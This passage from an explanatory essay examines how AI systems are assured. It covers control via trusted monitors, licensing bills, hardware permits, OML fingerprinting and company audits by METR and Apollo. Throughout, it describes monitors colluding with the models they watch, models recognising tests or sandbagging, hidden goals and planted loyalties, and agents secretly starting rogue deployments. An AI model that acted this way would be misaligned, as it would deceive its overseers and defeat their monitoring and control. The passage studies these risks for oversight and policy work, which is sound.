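Developers can get a partial guarantee by separating the job of judging actions from the job of blocking them. A short, verified program, like the one that filtered the hospital's emails, can block every action that the AI monitor hasn't approved. This proves that the monitor approved each action taken, but not that its approvals were correct. A reference monitor only has to compare a request with a list, whereas an AI monitor has to judge whether a permitted action is harmful, and nobody can write a complete list of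 harmful actions.

### What "trusted" means

In writing about AI control, a "trusted" model is usually one that its developer judges unable or unlikely to cause serious harm. Shah and colleagues suggest having weaker, trusted models supervise a stronger, untrusted one. They worry that a monitor with bad goals could collude with the stronger model by letting its harmful actions pass. Developers can test whether a candidate monitor understands its situation and plans well enough to collude. A monitor that can't do this qualifies as trusted, even though nobody has shown that its goals are good. A board member who hears that "a trusted model reviews every action" could easily mistake this for a claim about the model's values.

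Clymer and colleagues give an example in which a watchdog model monitors an agent, and the developer must use a trustworthiness argument to justify assuming that the watchdog is reliable. Control therefore still requires evidence about some model's behavior, but the monitor's job is narrower than the agent's, so the monitor is easier to test.

To test whether a monitor is colluding, Shah and colleagues describe changing real records slightly so that they contain a harmful action, then counting how many the monitor flags. A colluding monitor would have to miss such actions consistently, because if it missed only half of them, the chance of five in a row getting through would be about 3%. The test works only if the monitor can't tell the altered records from real ones, and audits for hidden goals already have trouble with models recognizing that they are being tested.

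A weaker monitor makes it easier to rule out collusion with the stronger model it watches, but it may also understand less of what that model is doing.

### Checking the result instead of the software

Election officials have a similar problem with voting machines, whose software is too complex for anyone to be sure it is correct. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposes choosing systems that are software independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

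Most American voters were already using such a system. They marked paper ballots, a scanner counted them, and officials could recount the paper by hand. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its own memory doesn't qualify, because a recount would repeat whatever the software recorded. In a journal article with the same title, Rivest (2008) sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

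Rivest considered two alternatives. Officials could confirm that each voting machine runs the certified software, but that wouldn't show that the software is free of errors. They could also test some machines on election day, but malicious software might receive a signal that it was being tested. An integrity check on an AI system has the first weakness, and an alignment audit has the second.

The approach would make an AI's goals matter much less wherever people can check its results independently. Rivest calls a system strongly software independent if officials can also correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election, and the same distinction is useful for AI tasks:

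| Task | Can people check the result without trusting the AI? | Can they put a bad result right? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a number into factors | Yes, by multiplying them | Yes |
| Paying invoices | Yes, by comparing bank records with orders and deliveries | Often, if the recipient returns the money |
| Listing every contract that contains a risky clause | Partly. Wrong entries are easy to spot, but finding omissions means reading the other contracts | Yes, until someone relies on the list |
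| Writing software | Partly. Tests show that features work but can miss a hidden flaw | Not after an intruder has used the flaw |
| Advising on a patient's long-term treatment | Seldom in time | Often not |

The tasks near the top are good candidates to give to an AI whose goals nobody knows. For those near the bottom, an independent check may take as much work as the task itself, or come too late. If another AI does the checking, the result again depends on software.

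Rivest also notes that software independence doesn't cover a voting machine that displays one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others, because there is no correct outcome to compare with until the voter has chosen. The same limit applies to an AI assistant that influences what its user wants. The user may check that it carried out every instruction and still not notice how it shaped those instructions.

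### How long the bound holds

Control works best on models that aren't much more capable than the people and programs watching them. Clymer and colleagues warn that it may stop working as models improve, because a superhuman model may find plans that no red team considered and may do work that people can't easily evaluate. Shah and colleagues likewise expect control arguments to be insufficient for highly capable systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

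The usual reply is that control provides time and evidence. An organisation can get useful work from a model while researchers look for better ways to establish its goals, and Banerjee and Aarne add that the organisation can withdraw the model if monitoring detects malicious behaviour. They also consider control the least developed of their four defences, so it may not provide much time.

Catching a model deliberately trying to cause harm is strong evidence about its goals, but a year without incidents is much weaker evidence. Clymer and colleagues describe models that behave well until they see a good chance of succeeding at something harmful, and effective safeguards remove those chances. A clean record while safeguards are in place is therefore a poor argument for removing them.

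A bound also no longer applies once the controlled model improves. If a developer replaces the model with a stronger one and leaves the monitor unchanged, every hash of the monitor will still match. But the red team tested the old model, so the developer has to run the evaluation again.

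## Reading a licence

Control limits what a model can do once a developer has decided to run it, while licensing concerns whether the developer may run it at all. In law, a licence is a government's permission to develop or deploy a model. In cryptography, it is a signed message without which a model or a chip won't run. A company can have either kind without the other. Neither is evidence about a model's goals unless someone required such evidence before granting it.

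### Registration and licensing

A car's registration shows who owns it, and a driving licence shows that its holder passed a test. AI laws and bills contain both registration and licensing requirements. A quick way to tell them apart is to check whether an official can refuse permission because of what the applicant submitted.

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Section 18 of the enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, resembles a licensing requirement but gives the state agency that receives filings no power to turn a developer down. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement has to identify only the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts, though the agency may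 ask for more.

A developer that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Breaking its own published safety framework could cost it up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The agency must also publish a list of the developers that have filed. A developer would stay on that list even if auditors had found a hidden goal in every one of its models, though a customer might mistake the listing for approval.

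New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to file disclosure statements, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) traces the New York and Illinois laws to the same template as California's SB 53, which is already in force. The template relies on published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and Illinois adds outside audits, but none of these is a permission that a state grants after examining a model.

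### What an applicant would have to show

The influential paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested that governments might license the development or deployment of the most capable models. The standards would include risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny of the model's behaviour, and monitoring after release. Developers would therefore have had to supply some evidence about behaviour as well as follow procedures. OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the US government later opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

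The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would license the organizations that check models but only register the developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they had followed it. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", or IVO.

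The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, requires an organisation applying to be an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The organisation must also submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would get faults corrected, how it would keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. A Commerce Department official must then find every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the organisation assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

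No applicant could meet that standard for hidden goals if it were read literally, since the best tool in AuditBench found only 58% of planted behaviours. Officials would presumably read it more loosely.

The bill also gives "acceptable" an unusual meaning, which is enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage and brings $1 billion a year in benefits. The damage averages $100 million a year, so the model would pass a simple comparison even if the 2% chance came from a goal it was hiding. An IVO can therefore give a favourable opinion without claiming that the model's values are good.

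The bill covers integrity mainly through security. A developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, and the developer must report any such change. But Trahan's summary lists no duty to prove that the model in use is the one the IVO assessed. The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the law might not cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

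The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, comes closer to making evidence about behaviour a condition of deployment. The Energy Department would test models for dangers including loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says that nobody could deploy a covered model without taking part in the programme and handing over code, training data and weights on request. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. As described there, the rule doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated would comply even if its model schemed throughout.

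A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching or exceeding human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A capable enough model would be illegal even if its values were perfect. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and "model review processes". The agency would decide what those reviews involve, so nobody can yet say what an applicant would have to show.

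In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

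Verifiers would compete for customers under the FRONTIER Act too. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that the threat of losing a licence would keep them honest. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the verifier could avoid revocation by showing that it had identified the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it.

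This threat would be weak if officials waited for disasters. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of causing none in five years, so a careless IVO could stay in business for a long time. Officials would have to retest some of the models themselves.

| Law or proposal | Integrity | Process compliance | Evidence about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois disclosure statement | None | Names, owners, contacts and a fee | None |
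| FRONTIER Act | Measures to protect weights from unauthorised changes | Registration, a published framework and yearly audits | Risk assessments, plus an IVO's judgement for the largest developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Access to the weights, which would let officials record a hash | Taking part in federal testing | Tests for loss of control and scheming |
| Anthropic's draft | Company security measures | Outside review of company practices | Outside assessment of models for catastrophic risk |
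| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Left to the new agency | Left to the new agency | Monitoring for dangerous capabilities, with the rest left to the agency |

### Taking permission away

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

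Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

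Involving a court has some merit, since an official who can stop any model can also stop one for political reasons. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being a target of the executive branch. But the FRONTIER Act already provides for hearings and appeals, and a court case could take too long if the danger is imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws.

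Two other proposals would give officials emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The planned SAFE AI Act would combine emergency authority with safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

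All these powers depend on someone noticing the danger. An IVO would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, but those 72 hours would never begin if the audit missed a hidden goal.

### A chip that needs a permit

A legal order to stop serving a model doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded. Some researchers therefore want to enforce permission through the chips. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND discuss one version, offline licensing, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). A simple design could work like this:

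1. The manufacturer builds an identity number and the regulator's public key into each chip.
2. The chip's owner asks the regulator for a permit.
3. If the regulator agrees, it signs a message containing the chip's number, a permit number and an amount of computing, such as 30 days at full speed.
4. The chip checks the signature and its own number. It also checks that the permit number is higher than any it has accepted before, so that nobody can reuse an old permit.
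5. The chip subtracts its work from the allowance and stops when nothing is left.

Counting work is safer than using an expiry date, because the owner might set the clock back. To withdraw permission, the regulator stops signing new permits. But a chip that has just received a 30-day permit could keep running for 30 days, so a regulator that wants to act quickly has to issue smaller permits more often. With weekly permits, 100,000 chips would need 5.2 million a year. Software would have to issue nearly all of them, and an automatic renewal doesn't mean anyone has looked at the model again.

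This basic permit also contains nothing about the model, so the chip would run a tested model and a stolen one equally well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate system, in which a separate "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip's work from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building such protection into new chips, retrofitting existing ones, or changing only the firmware or software.

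A guarantee processor could hash a model's weights and block the work unless a signed permit listed that hash. The permit would have to list approved models, because changing a single bit of a banned model's weights would change its hash and get it past a list of banned hashes.

| Rule in the permit | What the hardware can check | What someone must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Do no more than this much computing | Its own count of the work | How much computing is dangerous |
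| Run only these weights | The hash | That the approved model is safe enough |
| Run only models that passed a named test | A signed test result | That the test would detect a bad goal |

A permit to train a model is harder to judge because the weights don't exist yet. The regulator can examine the size of the training run, the data and the developer's plans, but not the behaviour of the finished model.

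The scheme can also fail in the same ways as remote attestation, including physical attacks by the machine's owner. A stolen signing key would be especially serious, since a thief could use it to issue permits for every chip that accepts it. If the manufacturer permanently built in a signature method that later proved weak, the regulator might have to replace the chips.

### What OML means by "loyal"

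*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the permission check into the model itself. The initials stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download the model, but it would give useful answers only to requests that came with the owner's permission. The paper calls a model "loyal" if it enforces its owner's policies through this check.

Suppose the original model answers a request *x* with *M*(*x*). The owner uses a secret key to create a permission, *p<sub>x</sub>*, that works only for that request. Cheng and colleagues measure the distance *d* between the original's answer and the converted model's, and set two conditions:

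- With a valid permission, *d*(*M*<sub>oml</sub>(*x*, *p<sub>x</sub>*), *M*(*x*)) must be at most a small number, *ε*<sub>utility</sub>.
- With an invalid one, the distance must exceed a larger number, *ε*<sub>robust</sub>.

The conversion doesn't improve the model's goals. The first condition requires an authorised answer to stay close to the original model's, so if the original flatters its users or secretly favours a politician, the converted model must do much the same.

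The check is also hard to enforce. If it were just a line of code that refuses requests without a valid signature, anyone with the files could delete it. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. They prove that this is possible if a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works, exists for the models in question. They also prove that no version is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions, who could reconstruct the model from its authorised answers.

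OML 1.0, the version that has been built, relies on penalties. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes the procedure. A company that wants to host the model puts down a deposit and agrees to get a signed permission for every query. Its copy of the model contains thousands of secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints. Checkers pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the planted answer and the host has no permission for that query, the host loses money.

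About 3,000 such checks would have a 95% chance of catching a host that skipped permission for one request in a thousand. Each question works only once, because the host learns it during the check, but Oh and colleagues found that about 4,000 fingerprints survived further training. A fingerprint is in effect a backdoor like those Souly and colleagues planted, so an auditor who found one by chance might mistake it for sabotage.

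A host that is willing to lose its deposit can still run the model for any purpose. Cheng and colleagues write that penalties after the fact can be enough to collect payment, but that loyalty requires a check before the model answers. By that definition, OML 1.0 is monetizable but not yet loyal.

Oh and colleagues use "loyal" more broadly, for a model that is owned and controlled by the community that built it and aligned with that community's values. But the alignment comes from separate training. They trained their example, Dobby, to favour personal freedom, libertarian ideas and cryptocurrency. They concede that attackers can easily remove alignment by retraining a model, because attackers know which behaviour they want to change. Fingerprints are harder to remove because attackers don't know what to look for, so a model may still carry proof of ownership after it has lost its alignment.

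### The case for licensing

Without a licensing law, developers largely decide what evidence about their models' goals to collect. An authority that can refuse permission could require them to collect more. It could, for example, license only IVOs that did well in a blind test on models with planted goals. The FRONTIER Act already requires applicants to name their metrics and methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill partly because it leaves such technical details out of the law, so they can change as methods improve.

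An authority could license one served system for one kind of use, and make the licence lapse if the developer changed the system or if monitoring found new misbehaviour. Attestation or a hardware permit could help the authority enforce those terms. An integrity guarantee would tie the licence to the system that the evidence was about.

A regulator can't obtain evidence that nobody knows how to produce. If it insisted today on near-certainty that a model has no hidden goals, it might have to refuse every applicant. If it accepted the detection rates that current audits achieve, it would probably license some models with hidden goals. Either policy may be defensible, depending on what the model could do and how well other safeguards would contain it, but the licence should state the risk that the regulator has accepted.

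## Reading a company audit

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the research organisation METR evaluated it. METR (2026) said it was mainly studying how far the model could speed up AI research. It wasn't trying to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and its summary did not assess the model's alignment, so the evaluation doesn't show that outside experts checked the model's goals. METR had ten business days of testing through an API, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

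A reader of any audit needs to know what criterion the auditor applied, what access the auditor had, what period the audit covered, and who could have deceived whom. Here, Anthropic could in principle have given the auditor a different model from the one it released, and the model could have recognised the tests.

A company audit examines the organisation as well as its models. The criterion is often process compliance, meaning whether the company followed its stated procedures.

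### What auditors in Illinois will check

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require such audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied", describe any "material deviations", and give "a detailed assessment" of its internal controls, which are the arrangements that make sure staff follow the rules.

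The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, and deals with models that get around oversight inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, so the auditor checks whether the framework covers the required subjects and whether the developer has kept its own promises.

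Suppose one company promises to test each new model for hidden goals in 500 conversations, and does so. Another promises 50,000 and runs 40,000. The first has complied, while the second may have a material deviation to explain, even though it has 80 times as much evidence about its model.

A company can also avoid deviations by promising very little or by weakening its promises. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can hardly break. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Illinois will make this harder to do quietly by requiring developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. But a company that publishes a weaker framework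 and follows it will still comply.

One clause of Section 10 goes a little further and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance might have to ask what evidence supports a claim that a model is very unlikely to escape its developer's control. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that ran a respectable alignment audit and honestly reported a clean result would probably comply, even if the model had a hidden goal.

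*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, but the act's text is narrower. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, outside the audit clause. The auditor must therefore check that the framework covers incidents, but not necessarily that the company reported each one.

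The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Which materials are necessary depends on the criterion. If a framework doesn't promise any study of a model's internal activity, the auditor has no obvious claim to the weights.

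The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The published report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, which will help readers judge for themselves what the audit has shown.

### The case for checking only compliance

Several technology trade groups opposed even this audit, arguing that Illinois was acting before there were certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. NYU Stern replies that this is why the requirement is modest. The auditor doesn't have to judge a model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate, because experts still disagree about how to measure them.

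This is reasonable. Alignment audits still miss many planted behaviours, so a pass mark written into law in 2026 might have become obsolete before the first audit.

Compliance audits can also find breaches that outsiders can't see. California's SB 53, too, makes large developers publish a framework and holds them to it, but it doesn't require an audit. Outsiders can compare a company's public promises only with its other public documents. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, did this with OpenAI's latest releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so. Outsiders can easily notice a missing document, but if a company secretly skipped a test it had promised to run, someone would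 have to see its internal records to find out. Under SB 53, that would probably take a whistleblower or an investigation.

Unsettled standards are a reason not to set a pass mark in law, but they don't explain why an auditor who has seen the evidence should give no opinion on whether the safeguards are good enough. METR gave such an opinion in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), without a statute telling it how to decide. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. NYU Stern itself wants other states to go further than Illinois and set standards for what an adequate framework contains.

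### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how far readers can rely on an audit. In the table, black-box access means using a model without seeing inside it, white-box access means being able to inspect everything, and grey-box access is somewhere in between. The costs are rough guesses, and the readiness dates are forecasts made in January 2026 that assume heavy investment.

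| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Black-box use of several versions of one system, with some internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | White-box access to all models, all training data, any process or decision | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice site inspections |
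| **Methods** | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking that the audited model is the deployed one, looking for deliberate underperformance | Continuous monitoring, extensive interpretability research (study of models' internal workings), review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation, taking sample chips apart, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers |
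| **Can detect** | Dangers that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documentation | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Capabilities that are hard to bring out, any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered chip supplies | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
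| **Cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Readiness** | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of the technology for levels 3 and 4 isn't ready. Cost looks like a smaller obstacle, since five million dollars a year would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 315 covers.

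Higher levels cover more of the company. An auditor may correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only its staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

Much of the rest of the gain is protection against a dishonest company. At level 1, the auditor largely relies on what the company says. At level 2, the auditor compares the tested model's answers with the deployed model's. Level 3 adds an account of all the company's computing, which would expose a large secret training run, and level 4 adds hardware and logs that the company can't easily falsify. These added measures are integrity guarantees, or steps towards them.

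Evidence about the model's goals also improves, mainly up to level 3. White-box access and training data are valuable. In the 2025 auditing experiment, all three teams that had access to both found the planted goal. But even at level 3, Brundage and colleagues list "unknown weaknesses in state-of-the-art alignment techniques" among the remaining uncertainties.

The level 4 methods give no reason to think that level 4 removes this uncertainty, even though it isn't listed there. Attested hardware, site inspections and tamper-evident logs make it harder for people to falsify evidence, but they don't make the evidence about a model's goals easier to interpret. Several independent teams would help only if they used different techniques.

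Brundage and colleagues define level 4 ambitiously, so that auditors would quickly notice if any assumption behind an important safety claim were false. If one of those assumptions is that a model has no hidden goals, auditors need a reliable way to find them, and none of the methods listed for level 4 provides one.

Suppose, as before, that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and that a clean alignment audit with a 58% detection rate cuts this to 4.5%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the company gave the auditor a cleaned-up model. If it did, the audit is no evidence about the model in use, and the chance of a hidden goal stays at 10%. The overall chance is then roughly 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4.5%, or 5.6%. Perfect proof that the auditor got the model in use would lower this to 4.5%. Lowering it further would take a better way to find hidden goals.

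### When the company deceives and when the model does

An honest company can pass on a model's deception without knowing it. If the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, the auditor will reach the wrong conclusion even when the logs are genuine and the employees are sincere. The auditor therefore has to ask separately whether the company is being deceptive and whether the model is.

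| What might be happening | Who deceives whom | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the auditor a safer model than the one it serves | The company deceives the auditor | Comparing answers, attestation, proofs of inference |
| The company hides bad test results | The company deceives the auditor | Repeating the tests, original logs, staff interviews |
| The company plants a secret loyalty | The company deceives the auditor and users, through the model | Training data and records, alignment audits, whistleblowers |
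| The model behaves well because it recognises a test | The model deceives the company and the auditor | Tests made from real use, study of its internal activity |
| The model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities | The model deceives the company and the auditor | Study of its internal activity, stronger attempts to bring out the ability |
| An AI agent secretly runs copies of itself on the company's machines | The model deceives the company | An account of all computing, monitoring |

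In the last row, tools built to catch dishonest companies also help against a dishonest model. A complete account of the company's computing would show an unexplained job whether an executive or an AI agent had started it. But it wouldn't reveal a goal that exists only in the weights, because such a goal uses no extra computing.

SB 315 addresses deceptive models through incident reporting, not through the audit's criterion. The act treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model does it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. As with the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, the duty to report begins only once someone has noticed the problem.

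### Audits completed by late 2026

No developer will need an audit under SB 315 until 2028, but METR has already completed several voluntary assessments. The broadest was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them.

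METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but not the means to make them highly robust. By including motive, METR considered what the models might try to do as well as what they could do, but it didn't find that their goals were good. The finding applied only to February and March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

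The companies couldn't veto the report, but METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have withdrawn partway through without METR announcing it, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it says that the need for good working relationships affected its decisions.

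METR's later reviews of Anthropic differed greatly in access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report, so they could criticise its reasoning but couldn't check its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data. It published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take more of the second review on trust, even though it rests on much better evidence.

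Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit.

OpenAI had already announced pilots with outside assessors in November. One is with the nonprofit research lab Transluce, which will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and other misbehaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

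Apollo Research's pilot is aimed directly at deceptive models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger behind thezvi, quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the team four claims to assess. In these claims, "subversion" means covertly working against the developer's intentions:

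- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This gives readers some protection against a company that misleads its auditor, because they can at least see which facts the company declined to confirm.

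By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access and that discussions were continuing. If Meinke is right and the limit stays, Apollo might be able to judge whether that part of training encouraged subversion, but it could not tell whether OpenAI's models had attempted it in internal use.

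## Finding the missing premise in a safety argument

Suppose Apollo's team gets all the access it wants at OpenAI and finds nothing wrong with a model. If someone then altered the model, that finding would be weak evidence about the altered version, so anyone who cares about a model's values has good reason to want an integrity guarantee too.

### How much risk an integrity guarantee removes

Call a running system bad if it would do serious harm in its intended use. It may be bad because someone tampered with it, or it may be intact and bad anyway. The total risk is

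*P*(bad) = *P*(tampered) × *P*(bad if tampered) + *P*(intact) × *P*(bad if intact)

A perfect integrity guarantee reduces *P*(tampered) to zero. Better training and better evidence that it worked both reduce *P*(bad if intact). Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with the system, and a 90% chance that a tampered system is bad. These figures and the table's two risks for an intact model are invented.

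| | Intact model bad 5% of the time | Intact model bad 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from tampering | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Risk from an intact model | 4.95% | 0.1% |
| Total risk | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Total risk with perfect integrity | 5% | 0.1% |

Perfect integrity removes slightly less than one percentage point from the total in both columns. That is about a seventh of the total when the intact model's values are doubtful and nine-tenths when they are well supported. Integrity therefore makes the biggest proportional difference for the developers who have done best on alignment.

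Nobody knows the real chance of tampering. Banerjee points out that outsiders never hear about the most successful sabotage, because victims don't want to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. If the chance were 10%, the total risk in the left-hand column would be 13.5%, and perfect integrity would remove more than half of it.

The 90% figure isn't absurd either. Google describes tampering that ranges from slightly altered weights to new behaviours that appear only on specific inputs. Some model file formats also allow an attacker to hide ordinary malicious code, which could harm whoever opens the file even if the model's goals are fine.

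Integrity checks also deter tampering, a benefit these figures leave out. An employee who knows that every change to the weights needs a second person's approval and leaves a signed record is less likely to tamper with them, even if the checks would sometimes miss it. The deterrent is weaker for an executive who controls the approvals.

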